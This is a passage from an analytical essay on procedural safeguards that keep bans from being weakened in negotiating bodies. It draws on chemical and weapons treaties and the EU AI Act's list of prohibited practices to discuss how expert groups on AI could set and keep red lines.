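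Under a two-thirds rule, the ban would need 35 votes, so nine industry members would have to vote for it. On the same assumptions, that would happen about three times in a million. A threshold this high lets a bloc of 18 members veto the ban. Capping industry at 17 seats would prevent it from blocking the ban alone, but without industry votes, the ban would pass only if all 35 other members supported it.

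Now suppose the ban is already in the text and its opponents need a vote to delete it. The same tie keeps it there. The members hold the same opinions in every row of this table:

| Hypothetical rule | Result at 26 to 26 | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to add the ban | No ban | All 26 industry members drop their objections |
| Two-thirds to add it | No ban | Nine industry members cross over |
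| Simple majority to add it | No ban | One industry member crosses over |
| Simple majority to delete it | The ban stays | One supporter crosses over |
| Two-thirds to delete it | The ban stays | Nine supporters cross over |
| Consensus to delete it | The ban stays | All 26 supporters give up |

Two treaties on hazardous chemicals allow a comparison of voting rules in practice. Under the Stockholm Convention, governments agree to eliminate or restrict toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. The Rotterdam Convention is milder, requiring only that importing countries receive information about a listed chemical and consent to the trade. Yet a single party can block a Rotterdam listing, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*, whereas a 75% vote can settle a Stockholm one.

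IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes how the parties to both treaties handled the pesticide chlorpyrifos when they met in Geneva in spring 2025. The Stockholm parties agreed to end its production and use. Days later, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it during trade. The decision rule probably contributed, but some delegates also worried that a Rotterdam listing would interfere with treaties that already worked. To reach agreement, the Stockholm parties accepted a long list of temporary exemptions, although the treaty's expert committee had considered many of the requested exemptions unnecessary.

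Chrysotile asbestos has been blocked for longer. Rotterdam's expert committee first recommended listing it in 2006, and the parties still had not listed it in 2025. In 2017 some governments proposed letting a 75% vote decide such cases, but pro-asbestos governments vetoed the proposal, according to Hazards, a workplace safety campaign magazine. A 2023 proposal to create a separate list for blocked chemicals went to a vote and narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Members who benefit from a veto will use it to keep it, so a group should agree on a fallback voting rule before anyone knows which clauses will be disputed.

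The possibility of a vote can encourage compromise even if nobody calls one. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* describes how countries in environmental talks look for common ground to avoid voting. This works only if members believe a vote could happen, which is doubtful in the World Trade Organization.

### A default that keeps the clause

In the final talks on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, delegates needed a two-thirds majority to make a substantive change to the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Supporters of the ban could therefore block an exception with slightly more than a third of the votes. The delegates never used the rule, and they had promised in advance to negotiate a ban, so the draft might have survived under a weaker rule.

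A protective default makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2023, the parties to the Stockholm Convention banned UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. The airline industry had wrongly assured the expert committee that it was already moving to alternatives, and the ban affected nearly 4,000 planes, each containing 8 or 9 grams of the chemical. In 2025, the parties reopened a listing for the first time in the treaty's history and granted an exemption. Many parties stressed that it must not become a precedent.

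An AI group could adopt a similar rule for any ban that reached its second draft, as long as members could still fix a clause that also banned a harmless use. Most of the power would then lie with whoever decided what went into that draft. Companies would also fight harder to keep bans out of it.

### Anonymous rating rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements without a face-to-face debate. A facilitator sends members a list of statements, such as "Governments should not use AI to score citizens", and each member rates them privately and gives reasons. The facilitator returns the spread of ratings and the reasons without names, and members rate again. After two to four rounds, the group keeps the statements that reach a preset level of agreement, often around 75%.

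In the hypothetical group, 75% means 39 members, so 13 of those from industry would have to support the ban. That threshold is demanding, but anonymity might help the group reach it, since employees can rate a ban highly without their employers finding out. No single member can block a statement, and members can't defer to a famous colleague whose ratings they can't identify.

Experiments have mostly favoured Delphi over ordinary discussion for questions with a known answer, such as estimates and forecasts. The question of whether to forbid facial recognition has no known answer, so this evidence can't show that Delphi preserves bans. Members may also move their ratings towards the middle of the group's without being persuaded, and the facilitator decides which bans they rate. Nobody can hold a company to a rating afterwards, because the company may never have given it.

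### Independent drafters and published reasons

Independent drafters can take suggestions from companies without needing their consent, so no company can veto a clause. But the drafters may decide to weaken it themselves. The chairs of the EU's code of practice did not need Meta's agreement, yet they moved discrimination off the compulsory list.

The format of a draft matters too. UN negotiators often put every disputed option in square brackets, including the weakest, and then argue over which brackets to remove. The governments that led the talks on cluster munitions instead circulated a single text and revised it after each conference, so a weaker alternative did not appear in the draft just because someone had proposed it. But these governments were not neutral drafters, because they wanted a ban. Whoever picks the drafters has a large influence on the result.

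Publishing each draft with a reason for every deletion lets outsiders respond before the text is final. This may have helped critics of the European code regain some of what they had lost on fundamental rights. But the American facial recognition talks produced a weak text even though officials posted the drafts online.

A useful reason would identify who asked for the deletion and what harmless use the old wording would have prohibited. "Stakeholder feedback" identifies neither. The drawback is that members may do their bargaining before the first public draft or in informal meetings, as happened in the UN weapons talks.

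### A duty to reply

None of this helps if the authority ignores the advice, as Axon did with its ethics board. A duty to reply would require the authority to accept or reject each recommended ban in writing by a fixed date. The US Department of Transportation, for example, must respond within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and give reasons for any refusal.

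Such a reply puts the refusal on record but doesn't prevent it. The board urged railways for decades to install systems that automatically stop trains before a collision, but Congress didn't require them until 2008. The evidence on AI bodies is thin, since the known cases show that silence does harm but don't show that replying helps.

### Scheduled review of the list

Under the AI Act, the European Commission must consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and report to the Parliament and the Council (European Commission, *Article 112*). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that officials missed the first deadline, in August 2025.

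The European Commission finished its review of the EU's list of banned AI practices in May 2026. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or rights without being covered by the existing list, and other EU laws must not fully address it. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for changes, mainly because the bans were so new. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed further bans. Officials counted those who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, which favoured the existing text, much as silence does in a consensus meeting.

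Some respondents wanted to forbid emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this because it lacked evidence that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would be insufficient. But those rules did not yet apply, so there could hardly have been evidence of how well they worked. Holding a review this early can end up deferring the decision on whether to add a prohibition.

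The Commission found that the bans failed to cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In July the EU added both to the list. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the duty of review, but lawmakers and governments had been pushing for the change before the review was finished, and the review may only have confirmed their case.

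The new ban is only partly a red line. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such images. They also may not sell a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, unless it has adequate safeguards. The second rule is closer to a threshold, but it is well justified because the same technology has lawful uses in medicine and for trying on clothes.

A yearly review gives opponents of a ban a regular chance to challenge it. In the EU, though, only new legislation can change the list of banned AI practices, so a ban stays if lawmakers do nothing. The stem-cell researchers' society had no such protection for its 14-day limit on growing human embryos. Reviews under the Montreal Protocol led to stricter limits, so the effect of a review seems to depend on who can change the text and what they want.

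### Leaving the forum

Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus talks and negotiated elsewhere. Both efforts began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states are still discussing autonomous weapons. Its first review conference, in the mid-1990s, produced only complicated restrictions on landmines. In October 1996, at a meeting of 75 states in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. States agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 121 signed it that December.

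Norway started a similar process after the convention's 2006 conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that campaigners left the consensus talks after one failed conference in each case. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have remained in consensus talks since 2014.

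A state had to endorse a declaration committing it to a new treaty before it could take full part in the final negotiations. During the landmine talks, the United States proposed a geographic exception and looser definitions. Under consensus, it could have withheld agreement until the other states accepted them. Campaigners lobbied those states to refuse, which they did, and the United States stayed outside the treaty. This is the clearest example here of a procedure preserving a limit, although the account comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for both treaties.

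The states that left the consensus talks still bargained with one another, and the cluster munitions treaty they wrote contains qualifiers. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions that can each find a single target and disable themselves, and it lets members fight alongside allies that have not joined.

Both treaties changed what their members did. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members of the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million landmines. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stockpiles they reported (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions (Mines Action Canada, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use by any member since 2008. States that expected to need these weapons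 were less likely to join, so part of this record reflects which states joined, but the destroyed stockpiles belonged to armies that had once planned to use them.

The states that stayed out include some of the largest military powers. In late 2025, UNODA (2025) listed 31 states outside the landmine treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States. The same four are outside the cluster munitions treaty, which has 112 members. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine were the only governments known to have used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and none of them was a member.

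Some members have also left. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in summer 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of regional security concerns. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty that March. By November 2026 the landmine treaty had 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Ukraine had declared a "suspension" that the treaty does not allow. A ban is harder to keep when a hostile neighbour has not accepted it, and all five states that withdrew are on or near the border of Russia, which never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine.

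Governments could write a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. Members of an expert group can also leave and publish their red lines with people who agree, as the signatories of the Global Call did. Either text would be stricter, but it would bind or persuade fewer of those most likely to cross the line. This is a serious problem for limits on the most capable AI models, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of these models.

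### What each procedure addresses, and its cost

| Procedure | Form of weakening it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to list prohibited uses | Renaming as a "concern"; deletion | Members may list only uses that nobody sells |
| Caps on seats and exclusion for conflicts of interest | Qualifiers and deletions that protect a product | Less technical knowledge in the group; caps do little under consensus |
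| Vote when consensus fails | Deletion or vague wording to satisfy a few members | Outvoted companies may disown the text |
| Default that keeps the clause | Deletion and late qualifiers | Mistakes in the draft are harder to correct |
| Anonymous rating rounds | Deletion because members fear their employers or defer to colleagues | Nobody answers for a rating, and the facilitator chooses the statements |
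| Published drafts with reasons | Unexplained deletions and moves to a footnote or annex | Bargaining may move to private meetings |
| Independent drafters | Qualifiers that a member demands in return for consent | Whoever picks the drafters influences the text |
| Duty on the authority to reply | Deferral by an authority that says nothing | The authority can still refuse |
| Scheduled legal review | Deferral to further study without a date | Opponents get a regular chance to seek removal |
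| Negotiating in another forum | Any form that depends on a veto | The states or companies that matter most may stay out |
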